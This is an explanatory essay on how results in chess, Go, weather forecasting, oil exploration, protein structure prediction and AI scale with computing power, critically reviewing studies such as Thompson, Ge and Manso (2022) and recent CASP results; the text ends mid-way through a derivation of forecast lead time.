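# How Problems Respond to More Computing Power: Thresholds, Increasing Returns and Plateaus

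## What it means for a problem to respond to more computing power

Weather services, chess programmers and AI companies buy more computing power because they expect better results, but how much the results improve varies a great deal from one problem to the next. An ordinary laptop can now finish some calculations that the largest machines of the 1960s could not, while on other problems a machine ten times faster gives only a slightly better answer. A forecaster predicting what computers will do in some years' time therefore has to ask, for each problem, what would improve if computing power grew a thousandfold, and by how much.

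Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *AI scaling*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take only a little over seven years.

### Compute and the returns curve

Compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a result, usually measured in arithmetic operations. Where nobody counted operations, researchers use a proxy, such as the number of chess positions a program examines per second.

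Two computers with the same compute can give very different results, because one may run a better algorithm or learn from better data. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying compute by the savings from better algorithms and data since a reference date. If today's program needs a quarter of the operations that a 2020 program needed for the same result, a computer running it has four times the effective compute it had in 2020. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to training AI models. They start from a developer's budget rather than a count of operations, so they also multiply by the gain from falling hardware prices.

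Nobody knows the size of these savings precisely. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (AI Impacts, 2017), drawing on Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six areas, estimates with low confidence that algorithms contributed between half as much as hardware and just as much. A single multiplier is also a simplification. Epoch AI surveyed algorithmic advances and found that some help at high compute but bring little benefit, or even make things worse, at low compute. A fourfold saving measured on a large machine may therefore be no saving on a small one.

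The returns curve is performance on a problem plotted against the compute spent on it, with the algorithm left roughly as it was. Its steepness at any point has a convenient measure in the elasticity, the percentage change in performance for a one per cent change in compute. In symbols, with $P$ for performance and $C$ for compute:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{dP/P}{dC/C}$$

An elasticity of 1 means that performance grows in proportion to compute. At 0.15, one per cent more compute brings 0.15 per cent more performance. Elasticity is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which some scales lack. Adding 1,000 points to every chess player's rating would not change who beats whom, so a "5 per cent better rating" makes no sense. Gains in chess have to be stated as rating points per tenfold increase in compute.

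### Five patterns and four curves

Suppose someone runs each of four problems with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute. The performance numbers below are invented, and each column has its own unit, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Compute | Logarithmic, 10 points per tenfold | Power law, exponent 0.15 | Power law, exponent 1.2 | Threshold at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
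| 10 | 10 | 1.4 | 16 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 251 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.8 | 3,981 | 1 |

With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance. The first ten points in the table require 9 extra units of compute, and the last ten require 900.

In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies performance by the same factor, so $P = C^{\alpha}$ (up to a constant). The exponent $\alpha$ is also the elasticity, which is constant along the curve. If the exponent is 0.15, the factor is about 1.4, and doubling performance takes roughly a hundred times the compute. When the measure is an error, where lower is better, the exponent is negative and each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

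Both of these columns show diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit of compute brings less than the one before. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing at MIT, said in a 2022 interview with MIT News that going from no computer to one is a huge change compared with going from 100 to 101.

Increasing returns are the opposite case. The elasticity is above 1, and performance grows more than in proportion to compute. With the exponent of 1.2, a thousand units of compute give 3,981 units of performance, so the compute behind each unit of performance falls to a quarter of what it was at the start. With the exponent of 0.15 it rises about 355-fold. This matters to anyone deciding how to arrange a fixed stock of machines. A thousand small computers, each producing 1, produce 1,000 between them if their outputs simply add up. Joining them into one big computer is worth it in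 the first case and a terrible idea in the second. (Outputs do add up when the job is drawing the separate frames of a film. They don't when the job is winning one game of chess, and then the large machine may be worth having however poor its returns look.)

On a threshold problem, compute achieves little below a certain amount and adds little above it. In the last column, increasing compute from 1 to 10 brings no improvement, and neither does increasing it from 100 to 1,000.

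A plateau is a stretch of the curve on which more compute brings almost no improvement. Sometimes this is because there is little left to gain, as when programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. But a plateau can also come before an improvement. The threshold column, for example, is flat between 1 and 10, just before its only improvement. A researcher can't distinguish the two situations from the flat stretch alone, and needs to know something about the problem, such as whether the measure has a maximum or how much calculation a full solution would take.

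A logarithmic curve is harder to tell from a shallow power law than it looks in the table. The elasticity of the logarithmic column falls as compute rises, from 0.43 at a compute of 10 to 0.14 at 1,000, where it is almost the same as the power law's constant 0.15. If compute then rises tenfold, to 10,000, the logarithmic measure gains 33 per cent and the power law 41 per cent, and with noisy data nobody would confidently choose between them. If compute instead rises a thousandfold, from 1,000 to one million, the logarithmic measure doubles and the power law nearly triples, and the gap keeps widening after that. A forecast far beyond the data therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the numbers.

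### Growth over time and returns to compute

Most charts of technical progress have the date on the horizontal axis, while a returns curve has compute there. The two kinds of chart are easy to confuse because compute has grown exponentially for decades.

In the same four columns, if compute starts at 1 and grows 2.6-fold a year, the logarithmic measure rises by about 4 points every year. Under the power law with exponent 0.15, performance grows by 15 per cent a year and doubles in just under five years. With an exponent of 1.2, it roughly triples each year. The threshold problem shows no progress for nearly five years and is then solved.

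Returns to compute diminish steeply along the whole of the 15 per cent line. The first doubling of performance needs 100 units of compute and the second needs 10,000. The line is easy to misread because, on a chart against time, it is an exponential with a fixed doubling time, so performance seems to be taking off. Under a power law, if compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, performance grows by a factor $g^{\alpha}$ each year, which is a slower exponential when $\alpha$ is below 1.

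So the trend over time will last only as long as the growth in compute behind it. If compute grew 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold, the 15 per cent would drop to 4 per cent, with no change in how the problem responds to compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which estimates returns in five fields, makes this point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance over several decades. It argues that as this doubling breaks down, further improvement in many fields becomes hard to pay for.

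Chess is another example. A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) charts the ratings of computer chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the quality of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns on an exponentially growing input would produce this linear rise. This is only rough evidence about compute, because hardware and algorithms improved together and the chart cannot separate their effects.

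Sudden improvements can also mislead. Thompson told MIT News that forecasts at NOAA, the American weather agency, improved abruptly when the agency installed a bigger computer. On a chart of forecast quality over time, such a jump could look like a threshold. But quality may still rise smoothly with computing power, and the jump may only reflect how much power the agency added at once.

### One ability in several units

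The pattern also depends on what one measures. Chess players have an Elo rating, on which a fixed difference in points means a fixed expected score. A player 100 points ahead can expect to score 64 per cent. Elo is a logarithmic scale for a quantity that statisticians call Bradley-Terry strength. Fogelson and colleagues explain this strength as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to strength and a single draw decides the game. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten times as many tickets.

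Suppose, for round numbers, that a program starts level with the human world champion and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points. After three such increases:

- its lead in rating has gone 0, 200, 400, 600, which is logarithmic;
- its strength relative to the champion has gone 1, 3.2, 10, 32, a power law with exponent 0.5;
- its expected score against the champion has gone 50, 76, 91, 97 per cent, which is the start of a plateau.

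All three lines use the same games. If each tenfold increase in computing power had added more than 400 points, the rating would still have shown logarithmic returns, but strength would have shown increasing returns.

The right unit depends on the goal. Someone who only wants a program that beats the champion stopped needing more compute long ago, because any cheap smartphone can now do it, as Fogelson and colleagues remark, but someone who enters a program in tournaments against other programs still benefits from every extra point. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that on any measure with a maximum, a developer whose compute grows more slowly eventually catches up with one whose compute grows faster.

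Outside games, the choice of unit can matter more, because what people care about may be very different from what they can measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that doubling the hardware adds twenty points of IQ, a logarithmic return, and that a mind twenty points above the cleverest human could settle scientific questions on which thousands of scientists have made no progress. Measured in discoveries, the doubling that produced such a mind would be worth far more than the first thousand scientists. Nobody has shown that discovery works like this, but the example shows why a modest-looking curve in one unit is little guide to the curve in another.

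### Where the question comes from

In AI forecasting, the question grew out of an argument about machines that improve themselves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered a system that uses computing power or better algorithms to think, and whose thinking produces faster computers and better algorithms. He called the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether each round yields more than the last. He proposed that each side of the argument write down its return-on-investment curve, so that historical evidence could count against it.

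He set out the positions by analogy with a nuclear pile, where $k$ is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The case for a $k$ below 1 relies on the claim that, on most interesting tasks in computer science, a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If so, an amount of work $w$ yields an improvement of $\log(w)$, and reinvesting that improvement yields $\log(w + \log(w))$, which is barely larger. With $w$ at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908, the second gives 6.915, and the third matches the second to three decimal places.

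Yudkowsky presents this as the argument of one camp. He contrasts it with human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls that comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and evolutionary time is a loose stand-in for compute. The logarithmic premise also has a weakness, because it generalises about "most interesting tasks" without specifying the unit in which their performance is linear. The Princeton post uses the same premise five years later, with chess as its example. It calls it very plausible that designing better machines is like chess, but grants that nobody can know for sure.

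Starting in about 2015, AI Impacts published a series of research lists that address how problems respond to more computing power, though most cover related questions. Its *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a workshop in January of that year, includes the questions of whether software improves smoothly or in jumps and how "lumpy" past successes in AI have been. A month later, its *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015) proposed finding out how much of the past progress in chess and in SAT solving (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) came from hardware and how much from software.

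*Research topic*, AI Impacts' list on hardware, software and AI, includes the question of how much marginal improvements in hardware and in software alter performance. It also notes that different types of problem, and different measures of performance, may behave differently. One proposed project would have researchers use modern methods on 1980s hardware, and another would have them use old methods on new machines. AI Impacts very roughly guessed that each would take 2,000 hours of work. It also suggested a project that would take much less work, which was to look at cases in which people had already run the same program on more than one machine.

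AI Impacts put the question most plainly in its 2017 page on marginal hardware. It imagined a general AI that runs on hardware $h$ with performance $p$, and asked how $p$ would change if more hardware were added to approximately the same algorithms. If performance grows more than in proportion to hardware, then when human-level AI first costs as much to run as a human, twice the hardware will already outperform two humans. AI Impacts also raised the possibility that extra hardware makes entirely new tasks feasible, which is the threshold case.

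AI Impacts had not investigated this question, but it listed four possible sources of evidence: existing software, brain size among humans, brain size across animal species, and past cases where more hardware made new kinds of computation possible. Software has an advantage over brains as evidence because an experimenter can change the hardware, keep the program the same and measure the effect.

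## Five fields compared, with oil exploration and protein folding

An experiment of that kind covers one program at a time. To compare whole fields, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used historical records of compute and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. They estimated how much results improved with each tenfold increase in compute.

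The data differ greatly among the five fields. The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019 and measure computing power in positions examined per second. The Go data cover programs since 1990 and measure it in arithmetic operations per second, with each program's rating inferred from the rank of its opponents and the size of the handicap. The weather data compare the total capacity of NOAA's computers with the average error of its temperature forecasts. The oil data come from BP's supercomputers and exploratory wells, and the protein data from an international competition.

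In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute:

$$P = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

The slope $b$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. They also fitted a power law to the same data, with the elasticity as its exponent.

| Field and measure | Data points | Change per tenfold compute | R² | Power-law exponent | R² of power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
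| Chess, Elo | 31 | +242 points | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Go, Elo | 104 | +246 points | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Three-day temperature forecast, error in °F | 22 | −0.33 degrees | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.92 |
| Protein structure, score from 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| BP's offshore exploratory wells, success rate | 33 | +43 percentage points | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that the fitted line accounts for. The paper's headline claim that computing power explains 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields is based on the range of R² in the fourth column. Temperature forecasts for four to seven days ahead gave similar slopes, between 0.30 and 0.36 of a degree, with R² between 0.73 and 0.92.

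The elasticities in the table are all much smaller than those for ordinary physical capital's effect on national output, which Thompson and colleagues put at 0.25 to 0.4, citing earlier estimates. Compute still mattered because it grew so quickly, at annual rates from 38 per cent in chess to 145 per cent in protein prediction. The average error in NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, but NOAA's computing power had grown nearly a trillionfold since 1956.

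### Logarithm or power law

Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in compute produces only linear improvement, and they contrast this with the power law that economists usually assume. Their own fits don't show which is right. The logarithmic line fits slightly better for three-day forecasts, while the power law fits slightly better for proteins and clearly better for Go. Even these comparisons are rough, because the R² for the logarithmic line is a share of the variation in the score, while the R² for the power law is a share of the variation in the score's logarithm.

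The two curves are hard to tell apart because the exponents are so small. For three-day forecasts, the logarithmic line gives an error of 3.0 degrees and the power law gives 3.1 at a million gigaflops (billions of operations per second), roughly where the record ends. At a billion gigaflops they give 2.0 and 2.4, and at a trillion, 1.0 and 1.9. The logarithmic line reaches zero shortly after $10^{15}$ gigaflops and then goes negative, which an error can't do, so the line has to bend somewhere. The power law never reaches zero, but it is also unreliable that far out, because the atmosphere itself limits how far ahead anyone can forecast and neither formula includes that limit.

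The protein line reaches the maximum possible score much sooner. At the compute estimated for AlphaFold2, the best system in the data, the line gives a score of about 89 out of 100. A hundred times as much compute would give 102.

For chess and Go, the power-law exponents of 0.05 mean very little, because Elo has no true zero. It makes more sense to convert Elo into Bradley-Terry strength, which does have one. A gain of 242 points multiplies strength by four, so the straight line in Elo is exactly a power law in strength, with an exponent of about 0.6. The claim that exponential growth in compute produces linear gains therefore fairly summarizes past results in the units people happened to record, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the curve beyond the data or in other units.

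### Compute, algorithms and the calendar

A bigger problem is that nearly everything in these fields improved over the same period. The calendar year alone predicts the logarithm of computing power with an R² of 0.98 for NOAA and 0.94 for BP. Anything else that improved steadily over those decades, such as satellites or the equations in the forecasting models, would have fitted the falling forecast errors almost as well as compute does. A high R² between two steady trends is therefore not much evidence that one caused the other.

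A standard remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, checking whether performance rose most when compute rose most. Thompson and colleagues did this in an appendix. The Go result held up well, at 209 points per tenfold increase in compute. The gain in three-day forecasts fell from 0.33 to 0.21 of a degree, and BP's gain halved to 22 percentage points. The chess estimate dropped to 93 points with a standard error of 55, too imprecise to rule out zero, and forecasts for four to seven days ahead showed no clear effect. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is harsh because it requires new hardware to improve performance at once, while programmers may need years to make full use of it.

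Thompson's team bases its main argument for causation on engineers' experiments. If a forecast has to be ready in one hour, NOAA can run the model for two hours and, if the forecast improves, cite that result when requesting money for a machine that does the same work in one. Thompson told MIT News that such tests, which organisations run before they buy, give his team a lot of confidence. The team names chess after 1997 as a possible exception, because the cost of the computers used for it fell from then on and there may have been less pressure to prove that extra compute improved performance. The team also argues from willingness to pay. Hardware prices fell quickly, so the owners of these systems could have kept performance the same and saved money, but they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on more compute.

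Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but neither shows how much. If a longer run improves the forecast, the improvement could be 0.33 of a degree per tenfold increase in compute, or 0.1. Thompson also said in the interview that users "must constantly redesign their algorithms" to take advantage of much larger machines. The slopes in the table therefore measure the combined effect of compute and redesign. Without the redesign, the returns curve would probably have been flatter.

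How much flatter depends on software's own contribution. AI Impacts puts this at 50 to 100 per cent of hardware's contribution, a range taken from Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The report covers logical satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mainly optimisation and scheduling) and machine learning.

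The evidence was uneven, and Grace called the report a collection of first glances. The clearest case was a commercial optimisation program, whose developers ran versions released between 1991 and 2007 on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on the same hardware. Programs of this type roughly doubled in speed every year from software improvements alone. In chess and Go, the data were consistent with hardware causing about half the progress. The estimate for physics simulations was also about half, but the figures came from a report that argued for funding such simulations, so its examples were probably flattering. In factoring, computing time had increased as algorithms improved, and Grace could not separate their effects.

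The two studies disagree about how much compute contributed to progress in chess. Compute grew by about 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points gained annually. If the slope were entirely causal, compute would have produced nine-tenths of the progress, whereas Grace's estimate is about half. If Grace's range is right and algorithms improved in step with compute, hardware alone accounts for between 120 and 160 of the 242 points.

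On equal hardware, version 4.1 of the chess program Rybka rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the best program of 2006, and a regression that includes only compute can't separate a gain like this from the effect of compute. On the other hand, the engineers who built Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, estimated while planning it that every tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points. The uncertainty is probably about a factor of two.

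A ratio of software to hardware gains is unlikely to apply outside the cases that produced it. Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* traced 128 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. Nearly half had barely improved since their first algorithm, while 13 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, far faster than hardware. The median family improved faster on larger problems, by 6 per cent a year for inputs of a thousand items and 28 per cent for a billion. The sample contains only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes all five fields in the table, so it supports the point only indirectly.

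### Oil exploration

Oil companies look for oil by sending waves into the ground and recording how different materials reflect them. A computer then solves wave equations to work out which underground structure would have produced those recordings. Until the late 1970s, computers could not do this in three dimensions, so surveyors collected data in two dimensions and built up a picture from flat slices. The full calculation would have required solving the wave equation many hundreds of times, and the researchers who first described the method called it "computationally prohibitive".

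Cheaper computing made three-dimensional modelling possible by 1982, and by 1991 companies had added a fourth dimension by tracking changes over time. Three-dimensional modelling required a threshold level of computing power, and a computer with half that power could only produce more two-dimensional slices. Thompson and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of wells succeed with three-dimensional methods and 30 to 35 per cent without them.

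The threshold depended partly on price, because a company had to be able to afford the calculation. Demand for computing power continued after the threshold was crossed. ExxonMobil had about 79 gigaflops in 1998 and 26 million gigaflops in 2019. An offshore well costs $650 million on average, so raising the success rate by one percentage point is worth about $6.5 million per well. A company can therefore justify buying a very large computer even if it improves the success rate only slightly.

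The BP regression covers only this later period, because BP's computing figures begin in 1999, so it provides no evidence about the threshold. Its estimate that the success rate rises 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute also cannot be taken literally. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or about 5.3 tenfold increases. At 43 points each, these would have raised the success rate by 228 percentage points, which is impossible because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

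The explanation is that the paper first removes a trend. Companies drill the easy sites first, and the paper estimates that with constant compute BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year. The 43 points are a gain relative to that falling baseline, and some of the adjusted success rates exceed 100 per cent. Over 21 years the assumed decline adds up to 294 points, so the analysis contains two very large effects that mostly cancel. The logarithm of BP's compute rose almost linearly over time, so a regression can hardly separate the two effects. A steeper assumed decline combined with a larger benefit from compute would fit nearly as well. The R² of 0.85 also describes only the variation that remained after the trend was removed.

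Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four oil companies but ended up using only BP. They excluded ExxonMobil and Total for having too few data points, and Chevron because they did not trust its data, in which the success rate often swung between 0 and 100 per cent from one year to the next. These reasons are sensible, but the largest coefficient in the study is therefore based on one company's wells.

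Oil exploration differs from the games because the remaining oil gets harder to find, while chess stays equally difficult from year to year. Thompson told MIT News that the companies use some of the world's biggest supercomputers to fight that trend. Performance in such a field can stay flat for years even though compute makes a large difference, because performance would have dropped without the extra compute. Flat performance over time therefore doesn't show that the returns to compute have plateaued.

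### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of units called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A medium-sized protein might have $10^{300}$ possible configurations, so no computer will ever try them all. Researchers test methods for predicting these shapes in a competition called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Participants receive the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is a perfect match.

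Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the competition and found only five systems whose compute they could determine. They had to guess for one of these, the first AlphaFold, and assumed it used four times as much compute as another system. Their slope of 6.7 points per tenfold increase in compute has a standard error of about 1.5, but with so few systems, a single wrong estimate could change the slope substantially.

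Google DeepMind's AlphaFold also changed the method. Its developers trained it on the roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over fifty years, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. It also compares a protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms, and uses the pattern of similarities and differences to predict the structure. The second version far outperformed everything before it. The algorithm, the use of data and the compute all changed between the bottom and the top of the regression line, and five data points are too few to separate their effects.

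The same paper's appendix describes a better experiment. Rosetta@home, a University of Washington project that spreads its calculations over tens of thousands of computers, tested its existing method with more compute by generating more candidate structures for each protein. The paper's text reports gains of 3 to 8 per cent per tenfold increase in compute, but the coefficients in its table are 0.003 to 0.008 on a score from 0 to 1, which is only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. The hardest proteins, the kind that the main regression covers, gained least. At 0.3 points per tenfold increase, a gain of 6.7 points would take about 22 such increases.

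The comparison isn't quite fair, because Rosetta@home used its extra compute to run a finished program more times, while much of AlphaFold's compute went into training. But it suggests that the 6.7 points depended heavily on having a method that could use the compute. Someone who measured the older method's returns curve in 2015 would have correctly concluded that more compute was nearly useless for that method, but a forecast of the next five years based on that curve would have been badly wrong.

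### After AlphaFold2

Predictions for single proteins now have little room to improve. At the 2020 round, where AlphaFold2 appeared, the median of the best scores rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) review the 2024 round in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* and report a small improvement by 2022 and almost none after that, even though AlphaFold3 had come out in the meantime. They attribute this to errors in the experiments, which prevent predictions from matching them perfectly. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise see barely any room for improvement in the backbone, the protein's main chain. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, participants did not miss the overall fold of any target.

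Even for single proteins, the best predictions haven't all reached the ceiling. Of the 54 units that the 2024 assessors scored, 21 had a best score under 90, and 18 of those came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids. Predictions of finer details, such as irregular stretches of the chain, can also still improve.

Most proteins work in combination with others, and the structures of these complexes are harder to predict. Accuracy jumped between 2020 and 2022, when participants applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes. In 2024 the median score for contacts between the parts was around 0.8 out of 1, only a little higher than two years earlier, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that easier targets may account for some of the gain. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 per cent of the targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about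 a quarter of those right. Many of these targets paired an antibody with the molecule it binds to. Such pairs are probably hard to predict because they have no shared evolutionary history for a program to learn from.

Using more compute at prediction time has had mixed results in protein folding. In 2024 a group called MassiveFold generated about 8,040 candidate structures for each of many targets and gave them to all participants. Predictions generally came no closer to the experimental structures, although some of the weaker groups improved. But the group that did best on antibody complexes also relied on extensive sampling, combined with an older method that simulates how two molecules physically fit together, though it still did poorly on three of eight targets.

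Extra candidate structures are useful only if the good ones can be recognised. For single proteins, ranking candidates by AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates works well, and the top-ranked structure typically scores within 0.02 of the best available on a scale from 0 to 1. For the contact surfaces in complexes, some of the benefit of extra compute is lost because even a method that compares hundreds of candidates with one another typically selects one that scores about 0.1 below the best, and the best competing method does slightly worse.

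RNA also folds, but the 2024 predictions of its structure were poor wherever participants had no similar known structure to copy from. Deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Accuracy has plateaued for RNA as it has for single proteins, but at a low level, with almost everything still to gain.

Predictions are also weak for the many molecules that switch between several shapes. The assessors counted five of ten such targets as partial successes, and a group predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one of those five. For a short flexible link between two parts of a protein, none of 35 submissions came close to matching both types of experimental data. Results were better for small drug-like molecules attached to proteins. AlphaFold3 placed about half of them accurately enough to help a chemist decide what to make next. But predictions of how strongly the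 molecules bind were poor, and did not improve when the organisers provided the correct structures.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that a shortage of data limits at least some of these areas. No other area has as much training data as single proteins, and none has results as good, though this is a correlation across a handful of areas. The shortage is extreme for RNA, since the public archive of structures added only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. The researchers allow that RNA may also be a harder problem in itself. They expect progress from more data, combinations of deep learning with physics, and better algorithms, but do not list more compute separately.

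Compute could still help indirectly, by producing data. One proposal is to run existing methods on many molecules, add the predictions that seem most reliable to the training data, and train again. Another is to train on physical simulations. Laboratories can also produce the data, and a project called OpenBind aims within five years to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. If the shortage of data is the main constraint, the value of a larger computer depends on how well computed data can substitute for laboratory data.

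Compute matters more directly when the goal is to predict many structures instead of better ones. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes how Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and academic researchers together added almost two million predicted complexes to a public database, which required more computing power and a faster way to search for related sequences. Each prediction is a separate job, so doubling the compute with the same program gives about twice as many predictions, whether or not accuracy is still improving.

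The organisers of CASP (2026) wrote that the 2024 results "suggest a performance plateau", and they chose categories for the 2026 round that focus on areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. The first reports from that round came at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team ran several prediction programs in parallel on one of the world's largest supercomputers, then selected the best candidate structures. This fits the idea that extra compute is useful when the candidates are varied and the selection is good. But the information came from the supercomputing centre itself and includes only rankings, not scores, so it is unclear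 whether accuracy has started to rise again and how much the supercomputer contributed.

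## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasts have almost stopped improving on some measures of quality, but not on all. The atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can predict it, but that limit is probably still several days beyond what forecasters can do now. Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), two forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, suggested in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* that predictions of hurricanes' paths had almost stopped improving and might never get much better. People often make the same claim about weather forecasts in general, and it sounds plausible because forecasts improve slowly.

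### How a computer forecasts the weather

A forecast starts with observations. Thompson and colleagues list more than 10,000 surface weather stations, 1,000 upper-air stations such as weather balloons, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and 230 satellites. Much of the atmosphere still has no instrument in it at any given moment, and every instrument has some error.

To produce the starting state for a new forecast, the computer takes the previous forecast for the present hour and adjusts it to fit the new observations, giving more weight to whichever is likely to be more accurate. The result, which meteorologists call the analysis, is an estimate of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure throughout the atmosphere.

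The program stores this state on a three-dimensional grid, with one value of each variable per cell. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, given its neighbours, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. It can only represent anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud, as an approximate average.

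Small differences in the starting state can grow into large differences in the forecast. Weather centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states to produce an ensemble of forecasts. If it rains on Friday in 40 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is about 80 per cent.

Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time step usually has to halve as well, because weather crosses a smaller cell sooner, so the total computation rises about sixteenfold. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has the leading physics-based global model, reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. That means more than 500 times as many columns of air and, if the time step shrank in proportion, nearly 13,000 times as much computation, before counting any extra layers. Running an ensemble multiplies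 the computation by another 50 to 100.

Many meteorologists would like a 1 km grid with 200 layers, which would represent mountain ranges much better. Thompson and colleagues estimate that this would take 2,000 times current computing power. NOAA's capacity has grown by about 48 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take 19 years to reach that level.

### Which measures still improve

NOAA's three-day temperature error nearly halved over half a century. The improvement can also be expressed as extra days of lead time. In regressions by Thompson and colleagues, three-day and five-day forecasts both improved by about a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in compute, but the five-day errors were 0.94 of a degree larger. Closing that gap takes about 700 times the compute, which makes a five-day forecast as accurate as a three-day forecast used to be. Each extra day of lead time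 therefore went with a roughly 27-fold increase in compute.

NOAA's compute grew between 50-fold and 90-fold per decade. The lower figure comes from the fitted growth rate and the higher one from the near-trillionfold total growth since 1956. If each extra day of lead time is associated with a 27-fold increase in compute, this growth corresponds to a little over one day of lead time per decade, close to the forecasters' rule of thumb of one day. However, the 27-fold figure, like the regression slopes behind it, does not isolate the effect of compute.

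The European Centre has the most detailed record for recent years. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) covers its scores up to mid-2025.

| Measure | Recent record |
|---|---|
| Lead time at which the correlation between forecast and actual pressure patterns falls below 80% | High, with no clear recent improvement |
| Average error of the six-day forecast, outside the tropics | Lowest so far in both hemispheres |
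| Share of ensemble temperature forecasts with a large error | Down from about 7% to 3% in 20 years |
| Share of ensemble wind forecasts with a large error | Down from just under 4% to 3% |
| Random error in cloud cover over Europe | Rose in 2021 and has not come down |
| Warnings of extreme wind, four days ahead | Best so far |
| Warnings of extreme temperature | Roughly flat, at a higher level than for wind |
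| Position of tropical cyclones, three days ahead | Best so far, with an error just under 150 km |
| Position of tropical cyclones, five days ahead | No similar improvement |

The first row shows little of the improvement in forecasting, and Haiden and colleagues give two reasons why. Variation within and between years hides small improvements, and single forecasts have improved less than ensembles. An ensemble can get better at estimating the probabilities of different outcomes even when no single run could have predicted the right one.

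Forecasts can also be more accurate in a year of easy weather. To allow for this, the European Centre compares its forecasts with those from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that it makes by applying one unchanged version of its system to decades of observations. If ERA5's forecasts also improve in some year, the weather was probably easier to predict. Haiden and colleagues credit the record for three-day cyclone positions to an easier season as well as to better models, because the errors had been roughly constant relative to ERA5's for a few years.

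In November 2024, an upgrade at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts raised five-day ensemble skill relative to ERA5 to its highest level yet. In the northern winter, the upgrade improved temperature forecasts by 11 per cent at one day and 2 per cent at ten days. The Centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts the resulting gain in medium-range skill among the most significant of recent years, a self-assessment that the scores support.

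### Why each extra day gets no cheaper

Suppose the starting state contains an error $e_0$ that doubles every $\tau$ days. After $t$ days the error is

$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t/\tau}$$

If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some level $E$, the useful lead time is

$$L = \tau \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

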